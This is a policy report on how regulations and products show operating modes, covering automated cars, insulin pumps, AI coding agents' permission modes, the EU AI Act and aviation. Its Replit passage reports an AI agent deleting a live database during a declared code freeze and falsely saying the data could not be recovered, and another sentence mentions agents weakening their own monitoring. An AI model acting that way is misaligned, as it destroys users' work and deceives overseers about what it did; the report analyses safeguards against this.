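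TNO has used a nine-item questionnaire to measure mode awareness in simulator studies with 23 and 38 participants. Studies of this size can detect a display that misleads many people, but they are too small to show that confusion is rare. Even if none of 38 drivers misread the mode, the true share who would do so could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range), or 12 per cent with 23 drivers. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants and no errors to show with the same confidence that fewer than one driver in a thousand would misread the mode.

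A questionnaire should also ask both who is driving and which activities the system allows, because a driver who knows that the car is driving itself may still wrongly think it is safe to sleep.

The timing of the questions also matters, because participants questioned after a drive may have worked out from later events what the car was doing earlier, and those questioned during it have a reason to look at the display. The most useful single test for Regulation 157 would probably be to interrupt people just after they take the wheel in response to a takeover demand, cover the display, and ask who is driving.

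### The six questions applied to both regulations

| Question | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which states count as modes? | Active and off, plus refused activation, takeover demand, automatic stop and some manoeuvres. | Automated driving, and any adapted performance where that applies. The October proposals would add a cancelled handover. |
| 2. Must the indication be continuous? | Yes, until the system switches off. | Probably. It depends on "while", which the proposed guidance reads as continuous. |
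| 3. Must it report the system's actual state? | Yes. Pressing the button does not produce the active signal if the system refuses. | In effect, since showing only what the user had requested would not prepare the user to take over. |
| 4. Must the system signal the changes it makes itself? | Yes. A takeover demand needs a light and a sound or vibration. | The October proposals would spell out similar signals and their escalation. |
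| 5. How distinct must modes look? | "A", "AUTO" or a standard symbol, plus a peripheral indication. No colour is fixed. | The means appear to be largely open. Common interface designs are on the programme for later work. |
| 6. Who tests whether operators understand? | The manufacturer provides evidence and the technical service assesses it. The display rules set no pass mark. | The manufacturer's safety case and later monitoring carry most of the weight. How authorities should assess information for users remains unclear. |

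## Automated insulin pumps and other closed-loop medical devices

An automated insulin pump adjusts its wearer's dose day and night and can change mode by itself while the wearer is asleep. The person who needs to know the mode is usually a patient or parent rather than a trained operator. The binding US rule for the software that controls these pumps has no clause on displaying the mode, but it requires manufacturers to show in a study that the intended users can use the device safely. Most of the rules for aircraft, trains and cars largely leave it to judgement whether users understand the system.

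### How a closed loop works

In a closed-loop medical device, a sensor measures something in the patient's body, software compares the measurement with a target, and a pump or other mechanism adjusts the treatment. The effect shows up in later measurements, which closes the loop. With an insulin pump, the sensor measures glucose, and the software increases the insulin when glucose rises above the target and reduces it when glucose falls. In an open loop, the pump delivers insulin at a preset rate regardless of the glucose level.

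Other closed-loop devices adjust a ventilator's oxygen, the depth of anaesthesia, or a drug that controls blood pressure. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers all of these. Some devices have several modes for one treatment. An anaesthesia machine, for example, may use different algorithms to put patients to sleep, keep them asleep and wake them.

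Mistakes that make blood glucose too low or too high are dangerous. When the FDA authorized the first insulin controller of this kind, it warned that a wrong dose or a lost connection could lead to either, MobiHealthNews reported.

### The modes of one pump

The Omnipod 5 is a small pump worn on the skin. Its control software runs on the pump, according to an FDA clearance letter (2025). The wearer operates the pump from an app whose home screen names the current mode. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, reproduces the description of the limited mode and the Activity feature in the table.

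| Mode or feature | How the pump sets the insulin | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Preset rates | The wearer |
| Automated | Software responds to recent glucose readings | The wearer |
| Automated: Limited | No more than the preset basal rate | The pump, after 20 minutes without sensor data or while a new sensor warms up |
| Activity | Software gives less insulin and aims for 150 mg/dL | The wearer, for example before exercise |

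The pump automatically switches to Automated: Limited when it loses glucose readings and switches back as soon as a valid reading arrives. A wearer could sleep through both changes. The pump handles missing data better than the Royal Majesty's autopilot did, because it detects the loss and gives the resulting state its own name. The name could still mislead, because it begins with "Automated" even though the pump is no longer adjusting the dose to current glucose.

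Suppose a wearer is ill and the software has been giving 1.5 units of insulin an hour instead of the preset 1 unit. The sensor fails at 1 a.m. and the pump enters the limited mode at 1:20. By 7 a.m. the wearer has received nearly three units less than at the earlier rate. If glucose had been falling instead, the pump could not have responded to any further fall. The sensor failure that changes the mode can also prevent the low-glucose alarm the wearer would otherwise rely on.

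Activity fits this report's definition of a mode because it changes the glucose target, though it isn't called one. A wearer who forgets to end it could have high glucose for hours even though the pump is working as designed.

### How often the pump leaves full automation

Changing a sensor that lasts ten days and takes two hours to warm up puts the system into the limited mode about 36 times a year, for some 73 hours in total. Lost signals and failed sensors add to that, and how much depends on the sensor, the connection and where the wearer's body is in relation to both devices.

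The wearer probably notices a warm-up because they have just fitted the sensor. It is harder to establish whether people notice the other changes, but the pump's records can help. Under the special controls described below, the controller must store alarms, the user's acknowledgements, and each loss or return of a connection. If an alarm sounded at 2 a.m. and the wearer acknowledged it at 7 a.m., they very likely slept through it. A missing acknowledgement is weaker evidence that the wearer didn't notice, because someone may see a message and not acknowledge it.

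### What the binding rule requires

The FDA's rule for automated glucose controllers began in July 2019, when Tandem Diabetes Care asked the agency to classify its Control-IQ software. The FDA did so that December and published the requirements in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A controller must meet these requirements, called "special controls", to qualify for the middle of three risk classes. Later manufacturers can then seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is quicker than full premarket approval.

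Several of the special controls affect what a user may know about the mode, though none requires an indication of it:

- A human factors study must demonstrate that an intended user can safely use the device.
- The manufacturer must have a training plan for users and healthcare providers.
- The device must maintain safe therapy when a connection fails or returns.
- The controller and connected devices must share necessary "state information", with examples such as battery level, pump status and error conditions.

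Requiring the controller to display its active mode would be awkward, because it may have no display. One Medtronic algorithm is software with no user interface, and a compatible pump or phone app handles its alerts, according to FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). The duty to share state information could require sending the active mode to whichever device has the screen, but the rule's examples do not include the mode. A clause naming it would fix this omission with little added burden.

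### What the guidance and the standard add

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA says that where a device switches between algorithms, users should be able to "identify the current operating mode and when the control algorithm switches modes", and it cites mode confusion as the reason. It also says manufacturers should analyse over-trust in automation and loss of awareness as hazards. The guidance followed a 2015 public workshop on closed-loop devices in critical care.

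If a fault or a change in the patient's condition causes the device to switch modes, it should notify the user, explain why it switched, show the current mode, and give the information needed to intervene. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device may continue delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, but it should show the user how much drug it delivered automatically, what the patient's vital signs have been, and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that the software accounts for doses it did not deliver.

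The interface should also prevent confusion about past operating states, which few of the other rules cover. A pilot or driver is normally present when the mode changes, but a pump user may be asleep. Someone who wakes at 7 a.m. and sees "Automated" on the screen cannot tell from that word that the pump spent most of the night in the limited mode.

All of this is advice, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. It would still have to persuade the FDA's reviewers before selling the device.

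The third document, IEC 60601-1-10, is a technical standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its usability clause, as amended by IEC (2020), covers the current values of the target, the controller's output, the controlled variable, and any other patient measurement the controller uses. A nurse could infer from these values that closed-loop control had stopped, for instance if the dose stayed constant while the reading climbed, but this takes attention and some understanding of the device. A mode label would be quicker to read. The standard also has provisions on alarm systems and on fallback modes, the states a device enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop control.

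| Document | Status | Indicating the mode | Signalling a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special controls for glucose controllers | Binding | No specific clause | No specific clause; the controller must log alarms and lost connections |
| FDA guidance | Advice | Users should be able to identify it | Notice of a fallback, with the reason |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary standard that the FDA recommends | Current values of the main variables | General provisions on alarms and fallback |

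IEC explains that "shall" in the standard is mandatory only for manufacturers who want to comply with it. Regulators can give such a standard more weight. The European edition reproduced in iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-1-10:2008* (2008) offered "one means of conformity" with the EU's medical devices directive of the time, which gave manufacturers a good reason to follow it, though they could choose another way to conform.

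### Testing whether users understand

A usability test before sale can supply evidence that a display rule alone cannot. The manufacturer first examines each step of using the device for errors that could cause harm. It then gives representative users the same training that real users will get and watches them attempt the critical tasks. For closed-loop devices, the FDA suggests connecting the hardware to a computer model of a patient. Testers can then disconnect a sensor or worsen the simulated patient's condition without endangering anyone.

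Under the guidance, manufacturers should validate that users understand how the system enters and leaves its modes and what they need to do when it does. If the instructions rely on the user to notice a dangerous condition and intervene, the test results should show that this is an adequate safeguard. An insulin pump's manufacturer could, for example, put the pump into its limited mode and ask participants whether it will respond if glucose falls. Some might read the screen correctly and still wrongly answer yes, which is the problem the Asiana pilot had with HOLD. An inspector who checked only for a label would miss it.

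These tests can be even smaller than TNO's driving studies. In its general advice on human factors, the FDA suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users. If none of the 15 misunderstands the mode, the true share of users who would misunderstand it could still be as high as 18 per cent, by the same calculation. Manufacturers learn more from such a test by asking why people made mistakes than by counting them.

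Participants in human factors tests are awake, newly trained and aware that someone is watching. After a pump has worked well for six months, the same people may have stopped checking it. The FDA acknowledges that automation-related errors are not always predictable until people use a device in realistic conditions. It therefore recommends collecting data during clinical studies on how users respond to faults and fallback modes, and says that human factors tests may sometimes need to take place during actual use. For insulin pumps, that should include nights at home, because a laboratory test is weak evidence of whether an alert will wake anyone.

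Training can address some of the remaining problems. The guidance suggests letting trainees experience complacency and failed alerts in practice sessions. This is feasible for hospital staff but seems harder for patients who learn to use a pump in one or two appointments.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms that need no action tend to respond more slowly or turn the alarms off. This effect, called alarm fatigue, is the main argument against sounding an alert at every mode change. An amendment to IEC 60601-1-8, the alarm standard for medical equipment, addresses alarm fatigue and nuisance alarms, and separates alarm signals from signals that only give information (IEC, 2020).

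As a made-up example of the trade-off, suppose a wearer's pump loses sensor data for 20 minutes on three nights a week, and one such gap in 50 lasts for hours. An audible alarm at every change to the limited mode would wake the wearer about 156 times a year, but only about three of those alarms would signal a gap long enough to matter. Waiting another hour before sounding the alarm would avoid most of the useless ones. The delay would leave the ill wearer described above half a unit short of insulin, which matters less than a night's sleep.

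The same delay could be dangerous if glucose was already low or falling fast when the data stopped. A sensible design would sound an alert immediately in that case, delay the sound in others, and show every change silently on the screen. The guidance allows this because it calls for a notice but does not require the notice to be audible. However, calling an alert a message does not exempt it from the alarm standard. The FDA says that an alert meant to control a risk counts as an alarm condition, and recommends evaluating it as part of the alarm system.

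Too few alarms can also be a problem, even when the mode never changes. For example, a ventilator might keep raising the oxygen to hold a deteriorating patient's blood oxygen steady. The patient monitor's alarm would not sound because the reading stays normal, and staff might miss the decline because they no longer adjust the oxygen by hand. The FDA recommends showing current and past delivery, with alarms if necessary, and warning the user when the device is near its limits. The FAA's "bark before bite" advice addresses the same problem in autopilots.

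### The six questions applied to closed-loop devices

The answers refer to the FDA's guidance except where they mention the special controls, which bind manufacturers of glucose controllers.

1. *Which states count as modes?* All automated, manual and fallback modes. The guidance does not mention armed modes, but it asks manufacturers to tell users the criteria for switching, which serves a similar purpose.

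2. *Must the indication be continuous?* Not expressly. Users should be able to identify the current mode, and a screen that they have to wake or unlock might be enough.

3. *Must it report the system's actual state?* In effect, yes, since a notice of a fallback should include the current mode. The guidance doesn't say what a phone should display after losing contact with the pump, when the last mode it received may be out of date.

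4. *Must the system signal the changes it makes itself?* It should, with the reason, when a fault or a change in the patient causes them. The guidance does not require a sound for every change.

5. *How distinct must modes look?* The interface should avoid confusion, but no symbol, colour or vocabulary is fixed. A patient who changes pumps may have to learn new names.

6. *Who tests whether operators understand?* The manufacturer tests representative users and the FDA reviews the results. The special controls make a human factors study compulsory for glucose controllers, while the advice to test understanding of modes is only in the guidance. Neither sets a numerical pass mark.

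## AI coding agents: permission modes and how products show them

An AI coding agent writes software, runs commands and tests the results on its user's computer. The user can choose how much of this it does without asking, and can change that setting mid-task, sometimes with one keystroke. A user who loses track of the setting may wrongly expect the agent to ask before deleting something. The rules described so far do not apply to these agents (the next section covers the EU AI Act), so the displays below are mainly the agent makers' own designs.

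### What a permission mode changes

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that connects the model to the computer. The user types a request, such as "fix the login page". The model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model proposes the next action, until the task is finished.

The model can access files only through the program, and the permission mode is a setting of the program. If the model proposes deleting a file, the mode determines whether the program deletes it, asks the user first, refers the decision to a second AI model, or refuses, just as caps lock determines whether the A key types "a" or "A".

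A user who wrongly thinks the agent will ask permission before acting may leave it alone with important files and lose work. A user who makes the opposite mistake may come back to find that the agent stopped at its first question, but this usually only wastes time.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for its agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains the two settings that its agent, Codex, combines. The sandbox, which the computer's operating system enforces, limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, presents combinations of these settings as modes for ordinary users.

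| Agent | Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plan | Read and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code | Manual | Read files and run read-only commands |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | Also edit files in the working folder, and usually move, copy or delete them |
| Claude Code | Auto | Edit files in the working folder, and take most other actions if a second AI model, the classifier, accepts them |
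| Claude Code | Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
| Codex | Read only | Read files and answer questions |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, without the internet |
| Codex | Auto-review | The same, plus actions beyond the workspace that an AI reviewer accepts |
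| Codex | Full access | Edit any file on the computer and use the internet |

Some of these names are misleading. "Accept edits" also allows common commands for deleting files. "Don't ask" sounds permissive but is one of the stricter modes, because the program refuses any action it would otherwise ask about. Manual mode is still named "default" in Claude Code's settings files, although most new sessions now start in auto mode.

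"Auto" is the most ambiguous name. The data company Snowflake also has an auto mode in its coding agent, CoCo, described in its *Permission modes*. Codex has both an "Auto" preset, which corresponds to "Ask for approval", and an "Auto-review" mode.

| Label | Who decides on an action that needs approval | What happens if the AI reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: auto mode | Usually the classifier | The program blocks the action |
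| CoCo: auto mode | An AI classifier | The program asks the user |
| Codex: Auto | The user | There is no AI reviewer |
| Codex: Auto-review | An AI reviewer | The action does not run |

A developer who moves from Codex to Claude Code and sees "auto" could therefore expect the agent to ask before using the internet, but in Claude Code a classifier makes that decision. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found the same loose use of terms in cars and robots.

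### Where the active mode appears

Both agents run in a terminal (a window for typed commands), in code editors and in desktop apps. They can also start helper agents, called sub-agents, that each take on part of a task. The table draws on the documents already named and on OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* and *Subagents*, which describe Codex as it was in May and June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
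|---|---|---|
| How the user switches | Shift+Tab in the terminal; a mode indicator in the VS Code editor; a selector in the desktop app | The command /permissions in the terminal; a control below the text box in the app and editor |
| Where the mode appears in the terminal | In the status bar, for example "plan mode on" | In a message when the user changes it, and in a summary after the command /status |
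| Does it stay visible there? | Yes | Permission mode is not among the footer items OpenAI names |
| Work in the background | The program refuses to start a session in bypass mode if it has no record that the user accepted the warning about that mode; if the only record is in a project's local settings file, the session starts in Manual, with a notice | Requests for approval appear over the current conversation, labelled with the one they came from |
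| Sub-agents | In auto mode, the main session's rules apply, whatever mode the sub-agent's own file requests | They inherit the sandbox and the user's current choices |

Claude Code has the better mode annunciation in the terminal, because users can see the mode without first suspecting a problem. Its symbols are less helpful, because manual and plan modes share a pause sign and the other four modes share a double arrow. Users therefore have to read the words to distinguish "don't ask", which refuses everything they have not cleared, from "bypass permissions", which allows nearly everything.

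The Codex summary contains more information than Claude Code's label. It lists the approval policy and the folders in which the agent can write, whereas "manual mode on" leaves out any exceptions the user has made. For example, if a user has pre-approved a command for running scripts, the agent can run scripts without asking even in Manual mode. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these exceptions in auto mode and restores them afterwards, so auto mode is stricter than Manual mode for some commands. A better design would combine the two approaches, with a short label always on screen and the details available with one keypress.

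Agents working in the background raise the same problem as insulin pumps at night, because the status bar shows the mode that is active when the user returns but little about what happened in between. Claude Code lists the actions its classifier recently blocked. The Codex app shows each automatic review with its outcome, such as approved, denied or timed out, and sometimes a risk level. This lets a returning user see which actions the reviewer approved, which is more important than seeing the ones it blocked.

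A prompt can also hold up work for hours if nobody is there to answer it. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt before deleting an especially important folder, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the deletion, and the agent can carry on with something else. Refusing is a convenient safe state for software, much like stopping is for a train.

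### One session, from planning to automatic approval

Suppose a developer working in a terminal wants Claude Code to plan a change before making it. She started the session without choosing a starting mode or enabling bypass permissions.

| What happens | Active mode afterwards | How she could lose track |
|---|---|---|
| She starts a session | Auto | Older versions started in Manual, and the notice about the new default appears only once |
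| She presses Shift+Tab three times | Plan | A fourth press returns her to auto mode without asking for confirmation |
| The agent presents a plan, and she chooses to approve each edit herself | Manual | Pressing Shift+Tab at this point approves the plan |
| The agent asks to run the tests, and she selects "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Auto | One answer both approves the command and changes the mode |
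| The classifier blocks three actions in a row | Auto, paused | Approving the next request resumes auto mode |

The third step is prone to a classic mode error. During planning, Shift+Tab exits plan mode. Once the approval request is open, the same keys accept the plan and the agent starts editing. Anthropic advises pressing Escape first, but this helps only users who have read the advice. The A320 had a similar problem, because selecting a new altitude could trigger a descent mode if the aircraft was levelling off.

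At the fourth step, she probably wants to get past one question. The option's wording is clear and the status bar changes, but she is thinking about the tests. If she remembers only that she approved a command, she will expect to be asked again before the next command.

The pause at the fifth step is a reversion. Claude Code also pauses auto mode after 20 blocked actions in total. A pause is easy to notice because requests for approval start appearing again. The return to auto mode is harder to notice, since the user may not realize that approving an action also resumes auto mode.

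If she had made bypass permissions available at the start, the session would be more hazardous. One press beyond plan mode would then select "bypass permissions", which has almost no checks. In plan mode, Claude Code would still instruct the model not to edit, but it would no longer block most edits the model attempted. As with the autopilot's "Vertical Speed" mode, one name would cover two behaviours. A label such as "plan mode on, edits not blocked" would show the difference.

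An administrator can change the mode from outside the session by disabling auto mode for a whole organization. A session already in auto mode then leaves it and displays a message that the settings have disabled auto mode, so the user learns both that the mode has changed and why. In earlier versions, a running session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

### How often people use automatic approval

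Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

The people at the upper end were unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the increase may also have occurred because people who disliked giving an agent so much freedom stopped using the product earlier.

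The study also predates the new starting mode. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, and auto mode was optional at first, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Most terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode, so the share of sessions with some form of automatic approval is probably much higher. More importantly for mode awareness, a user can now be in auto mode without having chosen it.

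Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that they may also have been attempting harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing context or a correction. The listed reasons do not include surprise at the active mode, but the list is incomplete and an AI model classified the reasons.

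*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions by real users, suggests that users watch agents less closely. They interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of cases, but objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. Most oversight in these sessions therefore came after the agent had stopped, when a user could still rewrite a bad function but could not restore a deleted database that had no backup. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API, and some of those may have been tests.

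Long turns make it harder to keep watching a status bar. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long.

Across the wider market, users' means of control vary widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had no documented way. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. On some business platforms, a person configures the agent in advance and an event such as an incoming email triggers it later, so nobody may be looking at a screen when it acts.

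The index relies on documentation, and the other two studies rely on records of what people did, so none of them shows which mode users believed was active. A user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied, absent, or wrongly expecting the agent to ask first. An experiment like the one suggested earlier for cars could separate these cases by stopping people mid-session, hiding the status bar, and asking what would happen if the agent now tried to delete a folder.

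### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the conversation

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him that he could not recover the data, but he was able to restore it by rolling back the database himself.

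Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model. An instruction makes the model less likely to propose a forbidden action, but doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. In an enforced mode, the program checks each proposed action and blocks those that are forbidden. Lemkin complained publicly that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

This was a kind of mode confusion, since Lemkin thought the agent was in a restricted state when it was not. The product had no freeze mode, so a mode display alone could not have saved the data, but it could have warned him by showing that the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a planning mode that would not change code. Both measures limit what the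 agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

Products now offer several ways to restrict an agent, which differ in how much they depend on a model's judgement. A user who doesn't want the agent to push (send changes to a shared copy of the code) can tell it "don't push", but this relies entirely on the model to comply, as in Lemkin's case.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier also reads limits the user states in the conversation, such as "don't push," and blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But the program does not store the limit as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and in a long session the program may condense earlier messages and lose the one that set the limit. The status bar would read "auto mode on" both before and after the loss, even though the agent could now push.

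For a firmer guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks a specified command in every mode, including bypass permissions. A deny rule can still miss a command written in an unexpected form. The Codex sandbox avoids this problem when network access is off, because the operating system stops the command from reaching the shared copy however the model writes it. But turning off network access also blocks harmless uses of the network.

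Any of these controls can fail if the agent can change them. Claude Code's classifier therefore blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, which would let it switch its own mode. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had weakened their own monitoring, which shows that a displayed state can become untrue. As with the selector switches in the FAA's rule, an indication is reliable only if it comes from whatever enforces the restriction.

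### ChatGPT: the model in the menu and the model that answered

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them preferred for its warmth, found that the system was sending some of their messages to a version of GPT-5 during emotional conversations. Many complained that they were paying for a choice of model and that OpenAI had changed it without telling them.

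Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety system that sent sensitive and emotional messages to models better suited to them. The system switched models temporarily, deciding message by message. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would soon do something similar, but users could not tell from that general announcement when a switch happened.

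The choice of model is an operating mode, though not a permission mode. Like a selector switch, the model menu showed the model the user had requested, even when a different one was answering.

Telling users only when they asked was a weak remedy, because they had to suspect a change before asking. The system also chose a model separately for each message, so an answer about one message might not hold for the next. OpenAI may have had a good reason to avoid an alert, since a person in distress could take it as a reproach. A small label with the model's name beside each reply would have given the same information without drawing attention to the reason for the change.

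Staufer and colleagues identify a related problem in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. It answers questions and takes actions on the web from the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the conversation. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Otherwise, a user can move from asking questions to delegating tasks without selecting a different mode, and may have no occasion to check which mode is active.

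## The EU AI Act, and what an aviation-style rule would ask of an AI agent

The EU AI Act does not expressly require any AI system to show its active mode. Its article on human oversight comes close, but it will not apply before December 2027 and covers only "high-risk" systems, which do not include ordinary coding agents. For now, the makers of coding agents decide whether users can see the permission mode.

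### Three articles of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

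- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation well enough to detect anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The article does not mention operating modes, but some of these things are hard to do without knowing the mode. Suppose a recruitment system has one mode that ranks applicants for a recruiter to decide on and another that rejects low-scoring applicants automatically. A recruiter who wrongly believes the first mode is active may plan to review the ranking on Friday, by which time the system has sent the rejections. She could have overridden the system's output, but she had no reason to do so sooner. A provider that hid the mode would struggle to show that its system complied.

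A provider could still comply without a permanent display. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may leave some oversight measures to the deployer. For example, the provider could put the mode on a settings page and instruct the deployer to check it every morning. Article 14 therefore supports a duty to let overseers find out the mode, but it does not settle whether the system must show the mode continuously or signal a change.

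Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their capabilities, limitations and oversight measures. A manual that left out the recruitment system's automatic mode would probably breach it. Monk separated two kinds of mode awareness. Article 13 mainly helps with knowing which modes exist and what they do, and Article 14 with knowing which one is active.

Article 50 covers more products, including chatbots, but requires less. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark artificially generated content so that software can detect it. Notice at the first interaction is enough. A coding agent could comply without telling its user whether it would ask before deleting a file. The article also would not have required ChatGPT to show which model had answered a message.

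### Which systems count as high-risk

One group of high-risk systems is AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The other group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Writing software is on neither list. But an agent's status can change with its use. A company that adapted a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants would generally take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

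A company might also use an agent to write control software for a water plant. That alone would probably not make the agent a "safety component", a term the Act uses in classifying systems as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has also published draft guidelines on classification, which may clarify borderline cases.

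Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a product to show its user the active mode. Both laws regulate the largest AI developers, mainly by requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The closest provision is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that left an out-of-date mode on a user's screen would rarely meet that definition.

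### Postponed duties and an unfinished standard

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready on time.

Even then, systems already on the market will have a grace period. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but a provider could argue that a routine update was not a "significant change" to the design.

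The standards matter because Article 14 is general. A provider that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and public comments closed on 7 October. Its headings include continuous monitoring, interventions triggered by alerts, reviews after the event, tests for automation bias, and moving the system to a safe state. None refers to operating modes. A clause on modes would fit under continuous monitoring and could still be added.

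Until the standard is final, providers can use guidance such as the *Human Oversight Guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Measuring success will remain difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. Car regulators have the same trouble defining "unambiguous".

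### Machines with a mode selector

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is much more specific about modes. Section 1.2.5 of its Annex III requires a machine whose modes need different safety measures or working procedures to have a mode selector that the user can lock in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The manufacturer may instead use another selection method, such as a password, that restricts certain functions to certain operators.

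The FAA assumes that a switch's position and the actual mode may differ, so it requires an indication other than the switch's position. The EU regulation instead tries to prevent the two from differing, by requiring the selected mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. This approach suits a press or a saw, which rarely needs to change mode by itself. It would work poorly for an autopilot, which has to change mode automatically to level off at the right altitude.

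Several other clauses deal with problems that coding agents share:

| Machinery Regulation | Equivalent problem with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| If one control performs several actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation | The same keys change the mode or approve a plan |
| If a mode allows work with a guard removed, hazardous functions must normally need sustained action on a control | A mode that bypasses permissions keeps working after the user walks away |
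| Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard | The agent edits its own permissions |
| A remote control must clearly identify the machine it controls | The user changes the mode of the wrong agent |
| An autonomous mobile machine must not operate if its remote supervisory function is inactive | The agent works overnight with nobody watching |

A machine with evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also communicate what it is going to do and why, where relevant. That can be more useful than a mode's name, from which the operator learns only what the machine is allowed to do.

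None of this applies to a coding agent on an office computer, which is not machinery. AI in machines will be subject to both sets of duties, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### EASA's proposals for AI in aviation

In November 2025 the European aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI-based assistance and "AI-human teaming". According to a trade blog, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, one specification requires shared awareness of the situation between person and system, and support for reassigning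 tasks between them. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

When a task passes between a pilot and an automated system, the operating mode changes, even if nobody touches a selector. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, gives the example of a pilot who tells an AI system to handle communications for the rest of the flight. According to the paper, both the pilot and the system need to stay "in the loop" when tasks move between them. But the pilot's instruction might stay in effect for hours, and a colleague who entered the cockpit later would need some way to find out about it. The existing mode annunciation rule would not help, because it covers only flight guidance.

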